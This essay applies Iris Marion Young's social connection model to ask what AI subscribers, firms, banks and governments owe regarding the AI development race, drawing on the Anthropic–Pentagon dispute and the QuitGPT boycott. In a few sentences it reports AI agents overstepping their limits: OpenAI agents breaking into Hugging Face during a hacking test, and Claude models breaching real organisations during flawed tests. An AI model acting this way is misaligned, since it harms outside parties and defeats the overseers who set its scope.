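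These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive, but they are poor evidence that it could stop for a year. They also came after the developer's own systems had misbehaved, when continuing would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the large run restarted.

A developer that says it can't stop alone may mean that stopping would ruin it, or that stopping would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. The pauses weaken the first claim, at least for short periods. The second claim is more plausible for some dangers than for others. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Restraining those agents reduced the danger from them regardless of what Google did. But if the danger is that somebody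 will soon build a system that nobody can control, one company's pause may only change who builds it.

Even then, the developer still has duties. Barry and Macdonald describe another of Teubner's ideas, interface liability, under which each member of a network has a legal duty to coordinate with the others and can be penalised for failing to. French law imposes something like it in parts of health care and social security. Under such a rule, "none of us can stop alone" would be a reason to seek an agreement, and a developer that never sought one would be at fault. American developers can evidently negotiate together, since six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord did not commit them to slow down and could not bind developers in China.

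The race still looks avoidable, at least within the United States, and most of the blame falls on developers and on governments that could regulate them but don't. The ordinary buyer bears little or no blame. Under the model, her responsibility is mostly to help get those who could change the race to do so.

### A buyer who wanted fewer limits

Some buyers do much more than pay. The contract dispute that led President Trump to ban Anthropic's products from federal agencies was about what the military could do with Claude. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose.

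Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports Anthropic's view that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights. The Pentagon maintained that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations. On 27 February, in addition to the president's order to federal agencies, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label, which the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut ties with the company.

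The courts disagreed about the designation. In August Judge Rita Lin called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. In September a different court upheld a parallel designation under another rule by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, which did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront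 enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

Neither court had to decide whether it was right to demand the removal of the limits, but the liability model can help answer that question. The Pentagon knew exactly which limits it wanted to remove and why the seller thought them necessary, whereas the subscriber has only a general idea that the race is dangerous and no say over any particular safeguard. If the military had removed the limits and an autonomous weapon had then killed civilians by mistake, investigators could have traced the decision to named officials, who could be held responsible without Young's model.

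The Pentagon's defence has some merit. A government answers to voters and courts, and it is not obvious that a private company should decide how an army fights. This argument should carry weight with people who worry that a few companies have too much power over everyone else. But it only justifies taking the contract elsewhere, which Judge Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do. Blacklisting Anthropic also threatened the company's business with other firms, which showed every developer that keeping a limit could be expensive. A seller could also lose customers by being more accommodating, as OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute set off a boycott of ChatGPT.

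The two limits concerned what a customer may do with a model, though, not how quickly developers build the next one. A closer parallel for the race would be a firm that threatened to move a $10 million contract elsewhere unless its supplier released the next model before testing had finished. Its executives would knowingly be asking the developer to skip some of its testing, and they would be much more to blame than customers who merely switch to a better product.

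### What buyers can still claim not to know

Excusable ignorance weakens a charge of liability, but events in 2026 made ignorance harder to claim. *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (AFP, 2026) describes the scale of the July break-in. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. Developers cannot claim ignorance of incidents they disclosed themselves.

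A large buyer has little more excuse. A ministry that signs a contract worth millions has lawyers and technical staff, and Barry and Macdonald's standard of reasonable effort would require it to read what independent investigators have found about its supplier. The subscriber probably saw the headlines too, so she can hardly claim not to know that AI might be dangerous. But Barry and Ferracioli's conditions also require that she could find out which reforms would help, and experts disagree about that. She may reasonably not know whether a pause would make anyone safer, or whether switching developers would be an improvement.

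A buyer's excuse also depends on when she paid. Someone who subscribed in 2023 and cancelled the next year knew much less than someone who renewed after the summer of 2026. Under Young's model the date doesn't matter, because both buyers now have the same task of changing the race.

### Whether talk of users protects companies

If everyone is responsible, companies may find it easy to avoid blame. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, think that moralising about individual AI use already has this effect. They mention proposals for carbon labels that would help users choose greener AI products, and calls for people to stop thanking chatbots because politeness uses computing power. ChatGPT carries a notice telling users to check important information, which leaves them to catch errors that result from how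 its makers built it. Maitra et al. do not think that people can simply combine individual and corporate responsibility, because studies of climate debates suggest that the two compete for limited public attention.

Young would reply that blaming some people does not absolve others, and Barry and Macdonald think the same is true of liability. If ten people push a boulder down a hill onto a car, and any five could have done it, the guilt of one does not reduce the guilt of the other nine. A developer therefore cannot defend itself just by pointing to its users.

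But the objection is about where people direct their attention, and a sound argument about who is responsible does not settle that. The evidence is mixed. Barry and Macdonald contrast the climate studies with the anti-sweatshop movement, in which activists blamed Nike by name and also asked shoppers to act. They think the two campaigns strengthened each other. The difference may be in what campaigners asked for, since advice to recycle or fly less focuses people on their own habits, while anti-sweatshop campaigners asked shoppers to complain to the company.

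Young's model is of the second kind, because privately changing one's own habits does not meet the responsibility it describes. Maitra and her colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility and that collective refusal has value. They mostly propose compensation for harm, product recalls, better design and new laws, all of which AI buyers can campaign for. The objection is still a good reason to distrust a developer that talks about shared responsibility without saying what it will do itself.

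### When people fail to act

Suppose the subscriber does nothing about the race for ten years. Young would criticise her, but under Young's model the failure would not add to what the subscriber owes, because the model is concerned with future action. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*. She thought that a person who has a responsibility and lets the time for meeting it pass is guilty of neglecting it. Otherwise the person could go on neglecting it for ever, because no past failure would count against her.

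One of Barry and Ferracioli's three related objections is that the model seems inconsistent over time. It gives people weighty reasons to act now, but if they don't act, their reasons later are no weightier. A subscriber who ignored the race for ten years would owe no more than an otherwise similar person who signed up yesterday.

They also think this is unfair. They imagine a country that can't help badly treated workers because it has wasted its money on the military and foolish economic policies. It could ask more prudent countries to pay a larger share simply because they have more capacity. Similarly, a developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing could say that it can't afford to slow down, and that a more cautious rival with fewer debts should do so instead.

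Their remaining objection is that people who expect no blame later for failing to act have less reason to act today. Barry and Macdonald add that a responsibility as vague as Young's is hard to enforce. Young hoped that citizens would call on one another to answer in public, but she did not explain why the powerful would listen if ordinary people could not make them.

A defender of Young can accept much of this. The subscriber might not be guilty for paying for an assistant, but she might become guilty if she never tries to change the race her fee supports. This brings Young closer to the liability model, which need not be a serious problem, since she always meant the two models to work together. It does more damage to Young's claim that people respond better when nobody accuses them, because it only delays the accusation.

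This revised charge is easier to check than the original. Nobody can trace what a single fee did, but it is fairly easy to find out whether a buyer ever joined a campaign or wrote to a supplier. Because no individual can change the race alone, a buyer would be blamed only for not trying, so someone who spent years in a failed campaign would not be to blame.

*The Untraceability of Structural Injustice* (Browne 2024) offers another way to take past conduct into account. Browne defends Young's distinction between structural injustice and injustice that is someone's fault, but finds Young's account too static and proposes that one kind can turn into the other. A developer's habit of releasing models quickly might begin as ordinary competition and become a fault once the company has seen the harm it can cause.

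All these replies assume that someone will be around to judge. Human extinction would leave nobody to assign blame, so the prospect of being blamed afterwards can't deter anyone now. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors, but they might have no remedy. Anthropic's reserves, for example, would cover only a fraction of a trillion-dollar disaster. If people had permanently lost control over AI, they might know who was at fault but be unable to do anything about it.

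People would therefore have to answer for the risks they take even if no harm has occurred yet, as drunk drivers do when the police stop them. Barry and Macdonald note that some legal theorists would shift the burden of proof when potentially dangerous chemicals may have caused injuries but nobody can establish the cause. A version for AI could require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Large buyers could also account for their conduct regularly. A ministry, for example, might report to parliament each year on what it had asked of its suppliers and whether they had complied.

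It is harder to imagine anyone checking on an individual subscriber, or wanting to. If no catastrophe happens, people will probably conclude that those who did nothing were sensible, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely is likely to think he drove well enough.

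## How much each kind of buyer owes

Young thought that people who share a responsibility can owe different amounts. A student with a $20 subscription and a ministry with a large contract both take part in the AI race, but the ministry can do far more about it. Young suggested that people consider their power, privilege, interest in change and collective ability, meaning their ability to act with others. These parameters, as she called them, guide a person's reasoning but do not provide a formula.

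### The four parameters

Power is influence over the processes that cause the injustice. Young's examples in *Responsibility & Global Labor Justice* are large clothing companies such as Benetton and Gap, which deal directly with small manufacturers and are big enough to change how they operate. She advised people who can't respond to every injustice to concentrate on those they can influence most. She also noted that the powerful often have the most to gain from keeping things as they are, so people with less power may have to put pressure on them.

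Privilege is what someone gains from her position in the structure. An American student who buys a shirt made in a sweatshop has almost no power over the factory, but she is much better off than the woman who sewed the shirt. Young thought such people have special responsibilities because they have more resources and can adapt to change without serious hardship.

Interest is a person's stake in ending the injustice, which is strongest for the garment workers. Collective ability depends on belonging to groups that can already organise people. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of a talk by Young, people can have collective ability without being powerful or privileged. Students in the anti-sweatshop campaign had it because they lived close together and their universities bought clothing in bulk.

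Young told that audience that the parameters help people decide "where to put one's energies given that one cannot do everything". She published the parameters in a 2006 paper, and in its abstract she claimed only to begin the task. According to a review of her unfinished book, *Responsibility for Justice*, her husband wrote that, apart from minor changes, the text was as she had left it on her computer in 2005.

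### Four buyers

Suppose four buyers pay the same AI developer. A student pays $20 a month. A software firm with twelve staff has built its only product on the developer's model. A bank has a $10 million annual contract. A government department spends about as much as the bank and also writes the rules for testing AI models before release.

The table shows how one judge might score each buyer from 0 to 3, a method Young did not use. The scores make it easier to see where another judge would disagree.

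| Buyer | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0. The developer would not notice if she left. | 1. She gets a cheap tool but has little money to spare. | 3. She will live with the results for longest. | 2. She has a student union and a university that buys AI. |
| Software firm | 1. It could move to a rival, with some trouble. | 2. It lives off the technology, but on thin margins. | 1. It wants the next model, though the developer might copy its product. | 1. It could join a trade association but has no staff time to spare. |
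| Bank | 2. The developer would work to keep the contract. | 3. It profits and could easily absorb a higher cost. | 1. It wants better tools, though an AI failure could disrupt its payments. | 2. Banks have industry bodies and regular access to regulators. |
| Department | 3. It can change what developers may do. | 1. Its staff save time, but it makes no profit. | 2. It answers for public safety but wants its own country's developers to win. | 3. It can bring developers and other governments together. |

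The student owes a modest effort, made with other people. She might spend a few evenings a term helping a campaign to get her university to ask its AI suppliers about safety. Someone who cares most about power would expect less of her, particularly in an exam year, while someone who remembers what students achieved against sweatshops would expect more.

The software firm is the hardest to place, because its whole income depends on AI. Calder, one of the business ethicists reviewed in Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling's *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* (2021), argues that anyone who benefits from a structural injustice shares the responsibility for restitution. By that standard, the firm would owe much more than the student. But Young counted privilege because privileged people can adapt without serious hardship, and this firm would close if it lost access to a model.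 Two judges who agreed about its accounts could still score its privilege as 3 or 0. It seems fair to expect the firm to keep its software easy to move between suppliers and to support other small firms that press for safer development, but not to risk its survival.

The bank owes much more, both in its negotiations with the developer and in what it says to regulators. People could disagree about how much influence it has, since its contract provides little of the developer's revenue but a well-known bank's opinion of an AI supplier carries weight with other banks. The bank's size makes it unclear who inside it should act. At Young's Carnegie Council talk, a participant who worked for IBM said she knew of no part of the company with the job of addressing injustices in production. Young replied that some companies have ethics offices, which work much like the offices that look after the brand,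 and that the pressure mostly comes from outside. The bank should therefore begin by giving someone the job of addressing these injustices.

A buyer should also avoid deliberately keeping itself uninformed about its suppliers. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling think Young's model can be used to condemn managers who add links to a supply chain to escape responsibility. A bank that bought AI through a reseller to avoid asking about the developer's safety record would be doing much the same.

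The department owes the most, mainly because it makes rules. If it left testing requirements weak when it had the authority to strengthen them, careful purchasing would not make up for that. Judges could still disagree about whether its purchases affect what it owes, since, like the parliamentary aide, it would have the same authority without them. The purchases may even make it a worse regulator, because officials who rely on a developer's tools have a reason to be lenient with that developer.

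Judges who agreed on every mark could still disagree about how to combine them. Adding the marks gives the student 6 and the firm 5, so the student owes more. Multiplying them, on the view that nobody can be obliged to use power she doesn't have, gives the student 0 and the firm 2, so the firm owes more. The department ranks first and the bank second under both methods, with 9 and 8 by addition and 18 and 12 by multiplication. Young gave no reason to prefer either method and would probably have distrusted both.

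The business ethicist Aßländer complains, as Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling report, that Young advises people on how to reason but gives no rationale for assigning responsibilities to them. He would sort responsibilities by layers of society, using the principle of subsidiarity, which says that the smallest unit able to do a task should do it and larger ones should step in only when it can't. Since no subscriber can slow the AI race, most of the task would pass up to the department and perhaps to agreements between governments. This answer is clearer than the one Young's parameters give, but it also gives the subscriber an easy reason to wait for a larger buyer or a government to act.

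### When everyone has the same interest

The marks for interest were based on the assumption that buyers would gain or lose different amounts from changing the AI race, which doesn't hold for catastrophic harm on the scale of human extinction. The bank's directors have as much interest in staying alive as the student does, so every buyer would get a 3.

The totals would then be 6 for the student, 7 for the firm and 10 each for the bank and the department. The student would drop from ahead of the firm to behind it, although nothing about her has changed. A mark that everyone shares cannot show who should do more. Privilege also matters less, because the gains from the race would not outlast the people who made them, though it still shows who has time and money to spend on prevention. Buyers therefore have to be ranked mainly by power and collective ability. On those two alone, the department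 scores 6, the bank 4, and the student and the firm 2 each.

In the sweatshop case, campaigners who looked to the people with the strongest interest in change also found those who knew the factories best, the garment workers. People don't learn how an AI catastrophe might start by being its possible victims. The developers' own staff know the most about that, since they see the results of safety tests, but they have no greater stake in survival than anyone else. Among buyers, the bank's security team may know the most, if it tests each model before letting employees use it.

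People can have an equal interest in survival without being equally worried about it. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's results may give little thought to a disaster that might happen in ten years or never. But Young was concerned with objective interests, so the executive's lack of worry does not make his interest count for less.

Young also thought that everyone has a greater responsibility to act against widespread, long-lasting violations of basic rights than against lesser injustices. She thought the anti-sweatshop movement had started a public debate because the conditions it exposed were shocking, widespread and predictable. Nobody can predict an AI catastrophe with the same confidence, so a buyer who thinks the risk is tiny will conclude from the same parameters that they owe less.

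### Discretion and deadlines

Young allowed people wide discretion over how to act, drawing on a distinction between duties and responsibilities from the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Robert Goodin. People meet a duty by taking a specified action, whereas a responsibility specifies an outcome and leaves them to judge how to pursue it.

That distinction gives buyers less freedom than it seems to. Following Goodin, Young said that someone can obey every moral rule and still fail in her responsibility, if she could have brought about the outcome and did not. A town council may choose when to repair a flood wall, as long as it does so before the rains start. Likewise, if there is some date after which nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe, a buyer who waits until after that date to act has failed in her responsibility, even though she may choose how to meet it.

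Nobody knows whether such a date exists or when it is, but buyers can instead use dates they do know, such as when their contracts end, when a public consultation closes and when a parliament will vote. The student can usually put off joining a campaign until next term without much loss, unless her university is about to sign a five-year AI contract. The department has much less freedom to wait if a law on testing is already before parliament. Buyers' remaining discretion is mostly over how to act, because any delay risks leaving it too late.

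When the deadline is unknown, campaigners can also be tempted to say, at any point, that there is no time to argue. That would be a poor way to carry out a responsibility that, for Young, involves persuading other people in public and listening to their accounts of how the system works. If the most frightened buyers pushed through a pause without listening to anyone, it might well be the wrong one.

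Philosophers disagree about what others may do to someone who delays. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling quote Young's 2006 view that people are accountable to one another for which injustices they choose to address, but that others "usually ought to accept" a choice someone can explain. On this view, others should normally accept a bank's choice to focus on fair housing if the bank can explain it. *Structural Injustice, Shared Obligations, and Global Civil Society* goes further, arguing that under certain conditions others can even force people to do their share. Its opening example is from December 2018, when years of pressure from advocacy groups led Thailand to ratify an international convention on working conditions in fishing.

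Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling worry that Young's model will lose what makes it distinctive if its recommendations become requirements. This worry seems reasonable for the student, whose contribution is valuable mainly because she and many others choose to make it. It is weaker for the department and the bank, because both already answer to other people for much of what they do, and because delay by a more powerful buyer harms everyone else more.

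### Workers whose jobs the tools threaten

Some people who pay for AI or use it at work are also its victims. A bank's call-centre staff may have to use an assistant that learns from how they settle complaints and could later replace them. A freelance translator who has to buy an AI tool to keep her clients is in a similar position.

Young would give call-centre staff a share of the responsibility for changing the system, as she did garment workers. She told the Carnegie Council audience that paternalistic aid treats some people only as victims, whereas her model credits them with the same agency as everyone else. She preferred to think of help as solidarity. She also had a practical reason to involve workers, noting in 2005 that some researchers had found that employers' factory-monitoring schemes often failed or did harm when workers had no meaningful part in them. Involving call-centre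 staff could help in the same way, because they know which questions the assistant gets wrong and which of its mistakes customers never notice.

The translator owes fairly little. She has to tell others what the tools have done to her trade, and join other translators when she can do so safely. Even this may seem cruel to ask of someone who is already losing her income, but Young expected victims to need support from people in safer positions. The clients and publishers who profit from cheaper translations therefore have to do their part too.

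Victims can also have conflicting interests. A member of Young's audience suggested that universal labour standards might help well-paid North American unions by shutting out poorer workers in Indonesia or the Philippines. If European translators won tight limits on AI translation, data workers in East Africa might lose contracts. A buyer committed to solidarity would still have to decide which group to support. Protecting jobs would not necessarily slow the AI race either, because the bank could promise to keep its call-centre staff while the developer trained its next model as fast as before.

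Care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy, starts from people's dependence on one another and the work of looking after them. From that point of view, Young's parameters leave too much to the person who owes something. That person considers her own power and privilege and decides what to do, perhaps without speaking to anyone the injustice affects. The political theorist Joan Tronto uses the phrase "privileged irresponsibility" for the way comfortable people can overlook needs that others deal with for them. She thinks good care depends partly on how the people who receive it respond. The bank would therefore have to ask its call-centre staff what they need and check later whether its help had worked. This is harder to do for a catastrophe that has not happened, though carers act every day for infants who can't tell them what they need.

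### Taking part in many injustices at once

The student probably also buys cheap clothes, flies to see her family and owns a phone with metals from dangerous mines. If each of these gives her a responsibility to organise with others, she won't have time to act on them all and still study. Young accepted that people can't work on every injustice they take part in, but she refused to reduce moral claims "to a more emotionally manageable size" because people find them overwhelming. She agreed with the philosopher Liam Murphy that members of an unjust society have stringent obligations, though she thought they meet them by working together for better institutions rather than by each trying to right every wrong.

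Young offered some help with choosing between causes. Her 2004 article lists connection alongside power and privilege, though she later dropped it as a separate parameter. She advised people to start with places they belong to, such as a workplace, a city or a church, and trace how these affect distant strangers. She saw that this might lead people to ignore severe injustices if they had not noticed their connection to them or did not want to see it. She also thought that a promising movement can be a reason to choose one cause over another. Given these considerations, a nurse who spends her free evenings campaigning for safer staffing at her hospital can reasonably do nothing about the AI race, even if she uses an AI assistant every day. The department can't make the same choice, because regulating AI is part of its work.

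Hahn, another critic in business ethics, objects that Young sets no minimum threshold of basic rights, which might have helped people decide which injustices to address first. Hahn instead makes responsibility depend on how much a person contributes to structures that violate those rights. A threshold would help the student choose between, for example, unsafe factories and unfair ticket prices. It would help her less with AI, because she would still have to weigh the data workers' present conditions against a catastrophe that may never happen.

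### Acting through the roles people have

In 2018, the philosopher Robin Zheng proposed a different way to keep the demands manageable. Social structures last because people carry out roles, such as parent, teacher, employee or citizen, in the way others expect. Every role leaves some room for interpretation. Zheng argues that people are responsible for structural injustice through the roles they already have, so they don't have to find time for separate activism. Each person should push at the limits of those roles to make them more just. A teacher might change how she deals with the quiet children in her class, and a manager might change how he recruits. Zheng reasons that if people throughout the system do this, the expectations that hold it together will change.

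Young had already considered a related idea, Goodin's task responsibility, in which a person's position gives her outcomes to achieve. She thought it would often fall short, because injustice can persist when everybody does their job well. For example, a clothing retailer's spokeswoman issues statements of concern that shift responsibility to distant subcontractors, and its lawyer ensures the contracts are legal. Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, describe software engineers who similarly treat their assigned job as the limit of their responsibility. Trainees given unsavoury work say they have to do what they are paid to do. In one historic case, an engineer wrote a program that moved an X-ray machine to different heights above a table, exactly as specified. A technician later set the machine to the height of the table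 top while a patient was lying there, and it crushed him.

Zheng's version is better protected against this, because a person can perform her role as her employer defines it and still fall short of the role as it ought to be. The government department, for example, expects its procurement officer to compare bids on price, function and security, and to finish on time. She could also ask each AI developer for the results of outside safety tests and record in her report which ones refused. When a colleague wants to award extra points for having the newest model, she could ask what the department needs it for. She could tell the officials who write the testing rules what suppliers will and won't disclose, and compare notes with procurement officers elsewhere. None of this would take much time, and her job enables her to do it.

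Her role also limits her. European Union law, for example, requires the criteria for choosing a bid to relate to what the public body is buying. She can mark a developer down for weak safeguards in the model on offer, but she would find it much harder to mark it down for rushing to train the next one, even though that rush matters most to the race. If she pushes too far, she may lose her job to someone who doesn't push at all.

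Assigning responsibility by role also leaves some work undone. Young pointed out that it was nobody's job to protect workers who tried to organise a union in a hidden factory. Few of the organisations that pay for AI employ anyone to think about how fast their suppliers ought to develop it. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, argues that each person's responsibility for justice involves taking part in global civil society, the campaigns and voluntary organisations that work across borders. A procurement officer would then have another role outside office hours, and we would again have to ask how many evenings it should take.

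## What a buyer can do alone

Young thought that a lone shopper's boycott changes nothing and leaves her responsibility unchanged. Yet most advice to worried AI customers is about things they can do alone and right away. A subscriber can cancel, move to a developer she thinks is more careful, or keep paying and give some money to AI safety work. On Young's view, none of these meets her responsibility, but they might still do some good. There is at least some evidence about cancelling, because a great many people tried it at about the same time in 2026.

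### The QuitGPT campaign

Dozens of left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties launched QuitGPT in late January 2026 to persuade people to give up ChatGPT. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, they objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc, a political fund that supports President Trump. They also objected that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was screening job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. About 17,000 people had signed up by 12 February. The campaign grew much larger at the end of that month, when OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon.

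The organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information in the public interest. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also wanted the company to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They said they were not against AI. OpenAI could meet all these demands and still train its next model on schedule, so a buyer who joined because she feared a catastrophe was supporting a different cause.

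The reported size of the ChatGPT boycott grew quickly. Farrant's *Cancel ChatGPT* (2026) gave the organisers' figure as more than 1.5 million on 2 March. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported 2.5 million later that week, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported four million in June. These figures don't count cancelled subscriptions, because the sign-up form offered several boxes to tick and only one said that the person had cancelled. Psst's introduction to its interview with the organisers credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel, but in the interview the organisers estimated that they had directly caused a little over 200,000 cancellations. Psst did not verify that estimate.

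The table shows how much OpenAI would lose in a year if everyone in each count had stopped paying $20 a month. It compares the loss with $40 billion, four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

| Claim | What it counts | Greatest yearly loss | Share of $40bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (12 February) | Sign-ups on the campaign's website | $4 million | 0.01 per cent |
| 1.5 million (2 March) | Cancelling, signing up or sharing a boycott message | $360 million | 0.9 per cent |
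| 2.5 million (early March) | Cancelling, pledging to stop or sharing news of the boycott | $600 million | 1.5 per cent |
| 4 million (June) | Signatures, social media shares and app usage data | $960 million | 2.4 per cent |
| Over 200,000 (organisers' estimate) | Cancellations the campaign directly caused | $48 million | 0.12 per cent |

Some subscribers pay more than $20, but many people in the larger counts were probably using the free version and had nothing to cancel. The shares also depend on the revenue figure used. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion when the campaign began, and using that figure would double the shares in the last column. Revenue lost from 1.5 million cancellations would be 0.7 per cent of the September run rate of $50 billion, and 0.5 per cent of the $70 billion that Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites from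 another report.

The organisers also claimed that their 200,000 cancellations had taken $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so this figure is an estimate. It is about 31 times the lost revenue, so the organisers probably multiplied that revenue by the ratio of the company's valuation to its sales.

Alberto (2026) estimates in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that OpenAI would lose $10 million a month if ten million people left ChatGPT, assuming one in twenty had been paying. Over a year, that is about 0.4 per cent of the $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026. He thinks the company would have to lose that many people every month for a year before anyone raised it in a discussion of quarterly earnings.

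A bank that ended a $10 million contract would withdraw as much money as 42,000 subscribers, and five such banks would reduce revenue more than all the cancellations the organisers claim. According to the organisers, one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to drop a contract worth over $1 million a year, equal to more than 4,000 subscriptions. An individual may well do more by objecting where she works or studies than by cancelling her own account.

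### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed the Pentagon agreement on 2 March, a few days after announcing it. Waite reports that he admitted the original looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that the new terms apparently gave stronger guarantees against domestic surveillance. On 28 February the number of people in the United States removing the ChatGPT app had risen by 295 per cent. Users may have forced the change, but about 100 of OpenAI's own employees and 872 of Google's had also signed a letter condemning the way the government was playing the companies off against each other. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers may fear losing them more than a dip in subscriptions. The organisers were still demanding an end to the political donations when they spoke to Psst.

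ChatGPT kept growing. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), puts its weekly users at over 900 million in February, over a billion at the end of August and 1.2 billion by the autumn. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives over 100 million paying users in December. That is about 70 per cent more than in February, when OpenAI had 50 million paying consumers and another nine million business users.

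OpenAI's sales grew by only 18 per cent in the second quarter, just after the boycott's busiest weeks, and then by about 50 per cent in the third, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. The boycott was too small to explain the difference. Third-quarter revenue and these growth rates imply that OpenAI took in roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Losing 1.5 million subscribers would have cost it $90 million a quarter and cut its growth by about 1.6 percentage points, and losing 200,000 would have cut its growth by 0.2 points.

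The later growth does not show that the boycott failed, either, because nobody knows how many more subscribers OpenAI would have had without it. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and AI agents that help customers automate work. Other things were pushing customers away before anyone had organised a boycott. According to Alberto, ChatGPT's share of US mobile use among AI apps fell from 69 to 45 per cent in the year to January 2026. Individual motives were mixed too. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore, had been annoyed for months by ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers when he heard about Brockman's donation and cancelled. Any count of the boycott's results would include his $20, though he might have left by the spring anyway.

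### When boycotts change a company

The best-known case for joining the ChatGPT boycott is *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman in the Irish Examiner. He thinks successful boycotts are narrow and easy. In 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, chose one target, the city's segregated buses, and stayed off them for 381 days. The Nestlé boycott that began in 1977 and the 2023 Bud Light boycott also had one target each, and people could easily buy something else. Campaigns to leave Facebook or Amazon failed, he says, because people had to give up too much. ChatGPT has close substitutes, and he reckons cancelling takes ten seconds.

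This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and a fair test would also have to count the narrow, easy boycotts that nobody remembers. Even in Montgomery, the boycott was one part of a larger effort that included a lawsuit, and bus segregation ended after the US Supreme Court upheld a judgment against it. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, is more cautious than Bregman. She says a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but enough people using their money to express a political opinion can put it under pressure.

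Alberto tries to estimate how many people are enough from an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. They put people into ten groups of 20 to play a coordination game. Once a group had settled on a norm, some members who were secretly working with the researchers began pushing for a different one. These dissenters changed nothing when they made up less than a quarter of a group, but at a quarter the whole group switched. In one trial, a single extra dissenter made the difference. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2026 would have been 225 million people. Alberto concedes that the experiment concerned norms in small groups. Its result may have very little relevance to chatbots, because the players needed to agree with one another and ChatGPT's customers do not.

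In *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, Ciriello accepts that boycotts sometimes work but thinks they leave the larger system unchanged. The Nestlé boycott changed how companies marketed infant formula, yet decades later unequal trade and precarious labour remain normal in world agriculture. Young would have predicted roughly this result, since a company can drop one bad practice and keep its customers, but it can't abandon a whole trading system on its own.

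Bregman's two conditions also work against anyone who wants to slow the AI race. A Montgomery passenger who stopped taking the bus walked or drove, so her fare did not go to another segregated bus company. A ChatGPT customer can leave easily because several other developers are competing for her, and that competition is what she objects to. Leaving may also get harder. In December OpenAI gave customers on its $20 plan personal agents that watch their email and calendars and can sign in to websites for them, and someone who has given an agent that access will need more than ten seconds to quit.

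### Moving to a more careful developer

QuitGPT suggested several replacements for ChatGPT, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Many people seem to have taken the advice. Alberto reports that Claude rose from outside the top 100 to first place in Apple's US app store and that its paid subscribers more than doubled in early 2026.

A buyer who switches to Anthropic still funds the race. At the rates in Anthropic's accounts, about $97 of the $240 she brings would go to computing other than serving customers, including training new models. She could still hope to slow the race indirectly, by showing other developers that caution attracts customers. Anthropic had just lost a government customer by refusing to remove two limits on military use, and the public rewarded it. But that reward was for limiting what customers may do with a model, and developers have no comparable example of customers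 flocking to a company because it released a model late. A developer also can't easily tell why a customer left, since it loses the same $20 whether she leaves over safety or because a competitor's model writes better code.

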